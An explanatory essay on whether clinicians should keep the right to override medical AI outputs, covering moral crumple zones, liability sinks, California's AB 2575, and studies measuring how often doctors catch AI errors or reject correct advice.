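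Green found this incoherent. If the score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to a judge. If it is meant to improve sentences, it has to change some of them, and then its accuracy matters. He thought the court should have examined whether COMPAS was good enough to use, instead of relying on judges to make up for the tool's faults with little evidence that they could.

His other main example is the first known arrest in the United States caused by a faulty facial recognition match. Detroit police arrested a Black man even though the match was plainly wrong. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief called the investigation "sloppy". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, officers would have to reject about 24 of every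 25 matches to avoid pursuing innocent people.

Green accepted that the officers could have investigated properly. But he objected that the chief and the vendors had put a very inaccurate tool into use and then, when it failed, pointed to the officers' duty to check it. An agency in this position can praise the algorithm for successes and blame the operator for failures.

### Moral crumple zones

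A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. Elish, an anthropologist, developed the idea from press coverage and official reports of well-known accidents.

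One was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, so the operators judged it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. The pumps had been working correctly, and the operators overrode them because the plant's instruments were misleading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident, and the press blamed human error in early headlines.

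Elish found the same pattern after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had spent most of their careers monitoring automation, then had to fly by hand in a confusing emergency. American coverage focused on their mistakes and gave less attention to the fact that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

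Aviation law shows how closely authority and blame can be tied. Under an American rule that Elish quotes, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. A clinician's right to override likewise makes her the final authority on the patient's care, which makes it easy to hold her responsible for the software's errors.

In one of Elish's cases, a medical one, the press and the courts looked to the manufacturer instead of the operators. In the 1980s a computerised radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that no dose had been delivered. The technicians' only sign of the fault was that patients complained of pain, and investigators had months to trace it before the story became public. This suggests that people blame the operator more readily when she seems to have had a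 chance to intervene, and a button marked "override" is good evidence that she did.

Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She chose accidents to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often operators take the blame unfairly.

### The clinician as a liability sink

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, applied the argument to English medical law. Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, described himself in the paper's declaration of interests as "a potential liability sink". The term comes from the heat sink, a metal part that draws heat out of a machine.

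Their example is a system that reads a diabetes patient's coded records and recommends treatment. It advises starting insulin, and the doctor can accept the advice or substitute her own decision. She may not know that the model is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, because she has never seen the data its developers trained it on. Its advice may also make her doubt her own opinion. But in its guidance, NHS England requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision and warns that she may be legally accountable for it.

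If the patient comes to harm, suing over the doctor's negligence is much easier than suing the developer. To succeed against the developer, the patient must prove a defect inside an opaque product, and under the English law of the time, software supplied without hardware did not appear to count as a product. The doctor's employer normally pays the damages, but only after the doctor is found to be at fault. The doctor could try to recover a share from the developer, unless the developer's contract rules that out.

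*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, a paper on moral responsibility, argues that it matters whom the patient sues, even though the employer pays, because a lawsuit can damage a clinician professionally and personally, and a developer who is never liable has little financial reason to make its system safer than the market demands. Doctors seem to expect to be blamed in any case. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault.

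Lawton and colleagues propose that the software give the doctor predictions instead of recommendations. The diabetes system could predict blood test results and the risk of a heart attack under each treatment, and the doctor and patient would decide together. The doctor would still be liable for that decision, but she would understand it. This only partly solves the problem, since a prediction can be as wrong as a recommendation, and Lawton and colleagues leave liability for a bad prediction to a reformed law on defective products.

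### The 2026 papers in The BMJ and The Lancet

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an analysis published in The BMJ in May, opens with an endocrinologist scanning a patient's thyroid. She takes a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the output, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, justify not doing a biopsy and reassure the patient. If the tool was right, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer and the doctor is liable for the delay.

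Nobody has forbidden this doctor to override, but paperwork and the fear of a malpractice claim deter her. A ban on retaliation by employers, like the one in S. 2997, would therefore hardly change her position. She also has her own clinical opinion, so the example does not depend on inattention. It shows how a doctor may let a probable error through even after spotting it.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. They call the assumption behind this "fragile" because it requires clinicians, who are already short of time and attention, to reliably catch the mistakes of complex software while caring for patients. They argue that relying on this review moves responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors.

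The Lancet followed in June with a viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), *Who's really in the loop*, who consider human oversight of medical AI more symbolic than real. They give three reasons:

- AI can amplify existing inequities in health care on a scale that no individual clinician could.
- Some harms fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and a model of oversight built around a single, supposedly neutral reviewer fails to detect them.
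- Clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning outputs properly.

The limits on a single reviewer are statistical as well as political. Suppose a model misses 10% of cancers in most patients but 20% in older Black women, and a clinic sees 30 such women with cancer in a year. The clinic should expect six misses instead of three. But a model that missed only 10% would still produce six or more misses by chance in about one year in fourteen, so even a clinic that learned of every miss could not be confident that anything was wrong. A doctor deciding one case at a time could not detect the difference at all, so someone has to pool the results from many clinics.

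Most of their remedies also lie outside the individual decision. They propose that clinicians treat AI as one input to a joint deliberation, that communities govern these systems and can suspend harmful ones, and that the law move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. Suspending a system would stop the same error from reaching the next patient, which no number of separate overrides can do.

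### Errors that people can see

Overriding can reduce errors even when clinicians miss most of them. Suppose a system gives 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and clinicians reject 10 of the wrong outputs and 5 of the 950 correct ones. They catch only 20% of the errors, but they still remove ten and add only five. If they rejected more than ten correct outputs, they would add more errors than they removed.

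There is also good evidence that people sometimes override well. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a model gave the workers risk scores from 1 to 20. If the model predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, the screen labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. For a time, a technical fault wrongly set some of the model's inputs to zero, so some of the displayed scores were wrong. The researchers later calculated the correct scores.

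Workers overrode the mandatory label, and did not investigate, in 43% of the cases that carried it by mistake, compared with 34% of all cases that carried it. The difference was larger where the fault had made a score too low. Among cases shown with a mid-range score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the families then accepted for services more than half of the cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the call workers seem to have picked out families who needed help.

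These workers had an unusually good chance to notice the errors. They had heard the call, they could look up the correct records, and they had learned to make the decision before the model existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether staff hired later would do as well. The errors were also faults in calculation, so the study doesn't show that workers could tell when a correctly calculated score would be a bad prediction. Green mentioned the result in a sentence and contrasted it with other work in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse.

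Clinicians can see many of the errors that software makes in health care. A model may be given a mistyped weight or lack data on a drug the patient took at home, and Adam Hart could see a dialysis catheter that the sepsis protocol did not account for. If hospitals removed the right to override because clinicians miss subtle errors, clinicians would also have to follow the software when they could see it was wrong.

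### Keeping the right without relying on it

Most of the critics would keep the right to override. Green wrote that the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight". He wanted governments to stop treating human oversight as a reason to adopt an algorithm, and proposed what he called institutional oversight.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify in writing that the algorithm is suitable for the decision. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the agency would consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision calls for individual discretion. If it planned to have people oversee the algorithm, it would need to show through experiments, first with laypeople and then with the staff concerned, that people can do so and that their decisions improve. It would also have to plan how to monitor their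 overrides after launch. The public or an elected body would then review the report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green's model for cities was an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's consent to use surveillance technology.

The critics' reply is persuasive against laws that relax other controls because a clinician is present, as the FDA's exemption for decision support does. It is weaker against Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight in addition to other controls.

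Green went too far when he suggested that people should improve or stop using an algorithm they do not trust without frequent overrides. Medicine has many useful tests that nobody would act on alone. A program that marks every suspicious patch on a scan may be wrong about most of them and still help a radiologist catch one they would otherwise have missed. Green's requirement for experiments suits such a tool better, because the experiments measure what the radiologist and the program achieve together.

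Some people who accept the doubts about human oversight conclude that the human should be removed. In August the investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argued in JAMA that AI on its own could outperform doctors who use it, so keeping doctors in the loop may make care worse, according to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. The law professor Nicholson Price is more cautious. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), he argued that the idea that physicians bear final responsibility fits modern medicine badly. He told Michigan Law that a tool meant to replace a scarce ophthalmologist loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to check every answer. In the short term he would give clinicians clear, limited tasks, and in the long term he would have regulators evaluate some systems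 for use without constant supervision, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

Green and the JAMA paper agree that people oversee algorithms badly, but they disagree about how good the algorithms are. Green, writing in 2021, had in mind government tools with high error rates, although he too would let a trustworthy algorithm make most decisions in tasks that need little discretion. A hospital choosing between these positions would need to know how well its system and its clinicians each perform alone, and how well they perform together.

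The problem of blame needs a separate remedy, because a clinician who keeps the right to override can still be easy to blame. California's AB 2575 would have addressed part of this problem by barring the "failure to override" defence. Green would not excuse operators altogether, but he would judge their fault partly by whether the agency should have been using the algorithm and whether the operators could reasonably have been expected to catch its mistakes.

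## The view that free overriding puts patients at risk

Hospitals, doctors' associations and insurers in California opposed AB 2575 because they expected that clinicians with a protected right to override AI would reject good advice. They worried, for example, that a nurse would dismiss a correct warning that a patient has sepsis. Some researchers go further and argue that once an AI system is more accurate than the people who check it, their corrections do more harm than the system's errors.

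### The coalition's letter

In a letter on 18 August, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), the coalition urged state senators to reject the bill. It objected that health care workers could override an output "without review or supervision" and "subjectively determine" whether to use information that might save a patient's life. It also warned that a hospital could become liable for responding to a clinician's mistake with discipline or peer review, in which colleagues examine how she handled a case.

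Suppose a nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert because the patient looks well, and the patient nearly dies. The hospital would want to know whether she had examined him. It might retrain her, and restrict her duties if she did it again. The coalition feared that any of these steps could bring a retaliation claim. Managers who expect such claims may leave poor judgement uncorrected, even if they would win most cases.

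The bill left hospitals more room to discipline staff than the coalition acknowledged. It banned retaliation "based solely" on an override, both in the final text and in the April version that the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes. A hospital could still have suspended the nurse for failing to take the patient's vital signs. The coalition's point is stronger if she did everything her training required but misjudged the patient. The override would then be her only mistake, and the hospital could hardly penalise her for anything else.

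The coalition also wrote that California's clinicians already "retain full oversight and responsibility". If so, they can already set aside life-saving information, and the bill would mainly have changed what an employer may do in response. The coalition and the nurses' unions therefore disagree more about who may judge a clinician for overriding than about whether she may override.

The nurses' association did not name any nurse punished by a hospital for an override. The coalition also did not identify a patient harmed by an override, and its argument depends on how often clinicians reject good advice, which researchers have begun to measure.

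### When corrections add errors

Two results from 2024 started the debate. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while physicians who could consult it had a median of 76%. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people working with a model outperformed the model alone if they were better than it at the task, and did worse than the model alone if they were not. Both results appear in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of the JAMA paper by Ezekiel Emanuel, the Khoslas and a fourth author.

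*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues against keeping doctors in the loop. Its argument rests on a point that Emanuel explained in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*. He said that as the AI becomes more accurate, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to be introducing an error.

The arithmetic is on his side. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that clinicians correct, and *f* the false override rate. Overriding removes *c* × *e* errors per output and adds *f* × (1 − *e*), assuming each case has one right answer. Clinicians therefore reduce the number of errors only if

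*f* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

If clinicians correct half of the wrong outputs and the system is wrong 10% of the time, they can reject up to about 5.6% of its right outputs before their overrides add more errors than they remove. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.5%. At Emanuel's figure of 99.9% accuracy, the limit is about one right output in 2,000, and few people are that consistent at any task.

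### How often clinicians reject correct advice

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in South Korea in which three professors of ear medicine and ten residents classified 100 images of eardrums as showing a perforation, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. The clinicians first worked unaided, then repeated the task three months later with a model's answer beside each image.

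The model was right on 95 of the 100 images. With its help, the professors improved from 78.7% to 89.7%, the senior residents from 65.0% to 93.8% and the junior residents from 54.4% to 86.6%, but no group did as well as the model alone.

Thirteen clinicians each looked at 100 images and received 65 wrong outputs and 1,235 right ones in total from the model. They replaced between 33 and 38 of the wrong outputs, more than half, with the correct diagnosis, but they also departed from about 100 of the right ones. Their false override rate was therefore about 8%, and they would have needed a rate below about 3% to improve on the model. In 33 of those departures, the clinician had agreed with the model's answer three months earlier, which Yi and colleagues attribute to ordinary inconsistency between readings.

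Clinicians rejected correct advice about 15% of the time when it contradicted their first diagnosis. They rejected contradicting advice, whether right or wrong, 104 times in total, and their final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of those cases. Junior residents were right after 8 of their 48 rejections and professors after 11 of their 26, so even the professors would have done better on these images by accepting the advice they rejected.

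Dermatologists rejected correct advice more often in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The system answered about 86% of the questions in the pool correctly. In 171 decisions the physician was wrong at first and the system was right, and in 61 of those (36%) the physician did not adopt the system's answer.

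These physicians had reasons for their refusals. They rejected correct advice in 33 of 50 cases when they thought none of the cited passages supported the system's answer, but in only 28 of 121 when they thought at least one did. With better citations, they might therefore have rejected fewer correct answers, although convincing citations also led physicians to accept wrong answers.

The largest of the three studies also came closest to a real task. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), since extended with a randomised trial, used written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. In the trial, 101 American physicians wrote management plans for six cases each, using conventional references for two, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for the other two. Software graded each plan against a list of actions that specialists had rated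 from harmful to essential.

Physicians with GPT-5.4 scored higher than those with conventional references, but lower than many AI systems working alone. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' actual plans or GPT-5.4's. These results count against the coalition's critics, because the physicians discarded useful advice, but also against removing physicians, because their plans contained useful actions that the model had missed.

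The trial doesn't show that the doctors considered and rejected those suggestions. Those who used the AI sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and some who had access never consulted it. Better software may reduce the loss. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 clinicians worked with a system that compared its diagnosis with theirs and commented on the differences. They scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether they or the AI gave an opinion first, against 75% with conventional resources. Neither score with the AI differed significantly from what the AI scored alone.

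### What the scores leave out

All of these studies presented the patient as a text or a picture. A written case gives the doctor and the model the same facts, so the doctor lacks the advantage Adam Hart had when he found the dialysis catheter.

Some of the measures of correctness also favour the model. In the ear study, the same two specialists labelled both the images that trained the model and those that tested the clinicians, and nobody confirmed the diagnoses in any other way, so the model had in effect learned its examiners' habits. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, the specialists rated medical harm and ignored cost, so a doctor who left out a marginal test or a line of counselling could lose points for a plan that many patients would have preferred. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models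 recommended more tests and referrals than the treating physicians. It also cites work in which clinicians seeing real outpatients produced more practical and cheaper plans than an AI.

Better plans may not make patients healthier either. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a hospital physician, replied to the JAMA paper by citing a randomised trial of AI decision support in Kenyan primary care clinics. Clinicians with the AI documented diagnoses and treatment plans better, but treatment failed about as often as it did without the AI. Emanuel himself told Southwick that only a few of the studies took place in real clinical settings. He said the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment was holding such studies back.

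### Rare errors and local failures

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. In the ear study, the clinicians added nearly three errors for each one they removed. Their overrides would still have been worthwhile if each error removed was more than about three times as harmful as each one added. Such a difference is unlikely for eardrums, but plausible for a system that occasionally recommends a lethal dose and is otherwise slightly better than the doctor. Wu and colleagues found that the recommendations of individual AI systems had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, mostly because they omitted something important.

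A system that does well on average can also do badly for a whole class of patients. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that recommends fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. Using the records of 6,928 patients, they estimated that following the model would have led to better results overall than the clinicians' decisions. Its advantage disappeared in some complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, where it may even have done worse than the clinicians.

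They then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex written cases, for which five sepsis experts had already rated the possible treatments. Physicians who saw the model's single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been only 31.8%. Physicians without AI chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

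A hospital that looked only at the overall result might have told its doctors to follow this model, and they would then have made far fewer good decisions in the cases where patients most needed them. When the model's recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a treatment one step away from it, such as one with slightly more fluid, and these adjusted plans were much more often optimal than plans further away. A simple count of acceptances and rejections misses this behavior, and the definition in S. 2997 would count such an adjustment as an override.

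Local failures are even harder to predict from a published score. If a hospital's laboratory changed the units it uses to report a blood test, a model that had outperformed doctors in every trial could then misread every patient's result. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an external validation and an audit in which models already in use performed poorly or unfairly without users noticing. Staff who can override a model have at least a chance to notice such failures, and a cluster of overrides may be a hospital's first sign of a problem.

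### Whether the limits matter for a given use

Defenders of the wider view can answer that every medical study has limits, and that critics should show these limits matter for the use in question. A specialist who answers a colleague's written question usually has only the record, unlike a bedside nurse, so the cases in *First, do NOHARM* closely resemble her real job. If she rejects correct advice in one of these cases, she cannot justify the decision by how the patient looked.

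Keeping clinicians in charge also has risks. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher rate than following any of the AI systems they tested. An imperfect system may be safer for a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist.

The reply is sound, but it applies equally to those who want to restrict overriding. They would have to show, for each use, that among patients like the hospital's own, clinicians' mistaken overrides do more harm than their correct ones prevent. The eardrum study comes close to showing this for still images from one hospital. No study described here shows it for sepsis alerts or for the nurses AB 2575 would have covered, and none tested whether peer review or discipline makes clinicians override better.

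### Reviewing some overrides

The coalition's complaint about overriding "without review" suggests a moderate remedy, which is to have a second person review certain overrides. Allegheny County's child welfare hotline had such a rule. Hospital software can enforce one with a hard stop, which blocks an order until someone else, such as a pharmacist, approves it.

Reviewing an override before it takes effect works for choices that can wait, such as whether to cancel a biopsy, but works poorly in emergencies. If Hart had needed approval to withhold the fluids, someone would have had to decide whether to give them in the meantime, and by his account giving them was the dangerous option. A hospital could instead review urgent overrides the next day, when it would know more about how the patient fared.

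Anyone reviewing a clinician's decision to override an AI has to be better placed to judge the case than that clinician. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system on 82 difficult hormone disorders. It put the correct diagnosis first in 57.3% of cases, compared with 34.6% for junior specialists and 65.9% for a senior specialist. If a junior specialist rejected this system's diagnosis, a second junior could add little, but the senior specialist might be able to tell whether the rejection was right. However, the study tested only one senior specialist, whose lead over the system could be due to chance.

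Senior doctors have little time, so a hospital would have to choose which overrides they review. In the ear study, junior residents made 48 of the 104 rejections, including 40 of the 71 that ended in a wrong diagnosis. Reviewing fewer than half of the rejections would therefore have covered more than half of the mistakes. It would also make sense to choose by severity, because a dismissed warning of a fatal allergy deserves a second look more than a dismissed vaccine reminder.

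However, a hospital that reviews overrides but never agreement recreates the pressure that nurses complain of. It could reduce this pressure by also reviewing a random sample of accepted outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly proposes that hospitals monitor how often clinicians and AI disagree and record the reasons for accepting advice as well as for rejecting it.

### Letting the system decide defined cases

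The more radical proposal is to remove clinicians from some decisions. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described one version in a keynote reported in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. His team had given AI assistance to 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, but on average they did not improve with its help, because they gave its output too little weight. He proposed that the AI read the cases in which its confidence is high and clinicians handle the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure.

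The prostate MRI workflow that Shojaei and colleagues described divides the work in a similar way. Emanuel and colleagues, by contrast, treat radiology as an exception where people and AI work best together, since AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. The two positions are compatible, because a model can be no better than radiologists across all scans and still be very reliable on those that are easy for it.

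A hospital would need a great deal of evidence to know that a model rarely makes grave errors. If the model makes none in *n* representative cases, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A model that makes no grave errors on 100 images could still make one in about every 33 patients. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 cases without a grave error. It would also have to keep checking a sample after launch, because the patients and the equipment change.

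John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, rejected autonomous AI for now, telling Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Most people probably wouldn't, but a chest-pain patient is a poor example of the cases that Rajpurkar would hand over to AI. A better example is a routine X-ray that the model rates as clearly normal. For such X-rays, a hospital can measure what its radiologists' overrides add before it decides to do without them.

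## The view that an override right works only under certain conditions

Many researchers in medical informatics and human factors, the study of how people work with machines, think that whether a right to override protects patients depends on how a hospital organises the work. They agree with the nurses' unions that clinicians need authority to reject an output, but consider it only one of several things clinicians need. They are more hopeful than the scholars who call human oversight symbolic, because they think hospitals can provide the rest and test whether they have succeeded.

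### The four conditions

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argued in *npj Digital Medicine* this year that a clinician's involvement does not by itself amount to meaningful oversight. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they name four conditions: the clinician must know the system, have enough time to examine its output, have the authority to dispute its advice, and have a practical way to step in.

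The radiologist in the earlier example, whose prostate model marked a patch of old bleeding as probable cancer, would benefit from knowing that bleeding after a biopsy can mislead the model. She needs time to read the scan and look up the date of the biopsy, and authority to report no significant cancer without asking the head of department. Her report must also take effect. If the hospital's booking software has already scheduled another biopsy because of the model's score, her override won't prevent it unless someone cancels the booking.

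The last condition becomes harder to meet when an AI agent carries out several steps on its own. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a qualitative study, concludes that clinicians may then need to know what the system has already done, what it will do next and when they can stop it. For example, if the agent has already messaged a patient, rejecting its diagnosis does not recall the message. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that a clinician must be able to work safely when the system is unavailable. This ability also matters for override, because a doctor who can no longer do the task alone has little to replace a rejected output with.

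Different people may have the knowledge, the authority and the responsibility. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* examines the discharge of newborns from hospital, where bedside staff, families and written records each hold part of the relevant knowledge. If AI drafts the discharge document, a professional is still responsible for the final version but may be unable to check much of it. A colleague who reports a mistake may have no control over the decision.

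*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the condition of knowledge into three parts, which are that the person must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. These distinctions help a hospital find out why its staff miss errors. For example, if a developer mentions only in a manual that its model was never tested on children, a radiologist lacks that information when she needs it. If the screen shows the warning in small grey type, she may not notice it. If she reads it but thinks it applies only to infants, she needs better training.

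One objection is that a list of conditions can explain away any failure. When clinicians miss errors, a defender of the override right can always reply that they had too little time or knowledge. In *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, Yu (2026) proposes a stricter standard, that a safeguard should be judged by whether it works in the circumstances where it has to protect the patient. There is also little evidence yet that governance measures reduce harm, as Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) acknowledge in *From model failure to system harm*. They present their own controls as safeguards that hospitals should test.

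### AMIA's four loops

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional body, has a broader proposal. It considers the phrase "human in the loop" popular but poorly defined, and AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions*, drafted this year, divide oversight into four loops:

- In the **design loop**, clinicians and patients help to build the tool and keep refining it.
- In the **clinical loop**, a clinician receives the output and accepts, modifies or overrides it.
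- In the **governance loop**, an organisation decides which tools to use, where, and on what evidence.
- In the **learning loop**, people monitor the tool after its launch, check its accuracy and fairness, and manage updates.

Adam Hart's refusal to give fluids to a dialysis patient belongs to the clinical loop. In the design loop, a kidney nurse could have warned that the sepsis protocol was dangerous for such patients. In the governance loop, the hospital could have required an examination before staff gave fluids in response to an alert. In the learning loop, someone could have noticed that nurses kept refusing fluids for dialysis patients and changed the protocol. Any of these steps would have protected the next patient, even if that patient's nurse was less confident than Hart.

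AMIA also sets minimum requirements, including transparency about training data, clear statements of limitations, clinical validation and monitoring after launch. It wants these rules in federal law because differing state laws could lead to inconsistent decisions. However, its draft says that a tool's risk depends on the degree of human supervision, and that tools whose output passes through a clinician are generally seen as lower risk. Ben Green's objection applies here, since a clinician lowers the risk only if she catches errors. Ranking tools by how well people actually supervise them fits better with AMIA's own statement that "clinician checks output" is not enough.

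Adding overseers does not always improve oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse. In a hospital, the radiologist might assume that the safety officer was watching for a decline in the model's accuracy, while the safety officer waited for radiologists to report one.

### Catch rate, false override rate and net benefit

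*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) observes that guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely specifies how to tell whether it is working. The main measures of this are the catch rate, *c* (the share of wrong outputs that the clinician overrides), and the false override rate, *f* (the share of right outputs that she overrides).

To turn these rates into an effect on patients, a hospital also needs to know how common errors are and how much each kind of override matters. Let *N* be the number of outputs and *p* the share that are wrong. Let *a* be the harm she avoids by catching an error and *b* the harm she causes by discarding a right output. The net benefit of her overrides, compared with accepting every output, is

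*N* × [*p* × *c* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *b*].

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer overrides 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. She catches 20 errors, misses 30 and discards 95 correct recommendations. Her overrides help overall only if the average benefit of catching an error is more than 4.75 times (95/20) the average harm of discarding a correct recommendation.

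Whether that is plausible depends on the task. A fatal overdose is far worse than an unnecessary call to the pharmacy, so someone reviewing doses could easily justify these rates. But if she discards correct sepsis warnings, *b* may be as large as *a*, and she would do better to accept everything. She could halve the required ratio, to about 2.4, by doubling her catch rate or halving her false override rate.

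The formula assumes that she makes the right decision whenever she catches an error. A doctor may correctly reject a wrong diagnosis and then choose another wrong one. If a fifth of her replacement decisions were as harmful as the errors they replaced, the required ratio would rise from 4.75 to about 5.9. A positive result shows only that she improves on the system. Gaube and colleagues reserve "synergy" for the more demanding case in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

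A clinician's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many of an AI model's errors she will catch. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that a second reader adds safety only if she does not fail on the same cases as the model for the same reasons. Suppose a doctor working alone misdiagnoses 15% of all her patients but 70% of the patients the model misdiagnoses, because unusual symptoms mislead both. Unless something prompts her to look again, she will catch only about 30% of the model's errors.

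### Ability and readiness

A reviewer can catch a larger share of errors by getting better at recognising them, or simply by overriding more often. Signal detection theory, which *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies to AI-assisted decisions, measures a person's ability to tell a signal from noise separately from how much evidence she requires before acting.

The standard version of the theory assumes that the evidence for an error follows one bell curve for right outputs and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. Suppose the reviewer in the example becomes more willing to override but no better at recognising errors, and her false override rate rises from 10% to 20%. Under the standard version, her catch rate then rises from 40% to about 57%. Per 1,000 recommendations, she removes about nine more errors but also discards 95 more right recommendations, or about eleven for each extra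 error she catches.

Protecting the overseer from discipline would probably mainly make her more willing to override the system, whereas knowledge and time should make her better at judging when to do so. That is the best argument for treating authority as only one of four conditions. Greater willingness can still be worthwhile where errors are dangerous. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best threshold for overriding depends on how good or bad each outcome would be.

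### Planted errors in simulation

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to insert known errors into a simulated task. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct; 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%. When it was correct, both groups were right about 80% of the time.

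Those percentages count an error as caught only if the radiologist rejected the suggestion and also found the right answer. They may not hold in ordinary work, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. A radiologist who sees that many bad suggestions may become suspicious, while one whose system errs once in a hundred scans has less reason to check.

A test also needs a comparison group that does not see the AI's output. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis in 51 consultations, and doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of them (57%). For a second group of doctors, the researchers generated the AI's suggestions but did not show them, and these doctors made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 cases (40%). At that rate, about 21 of the 29 errors would have happened without the doctors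 seeing the suggestions, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

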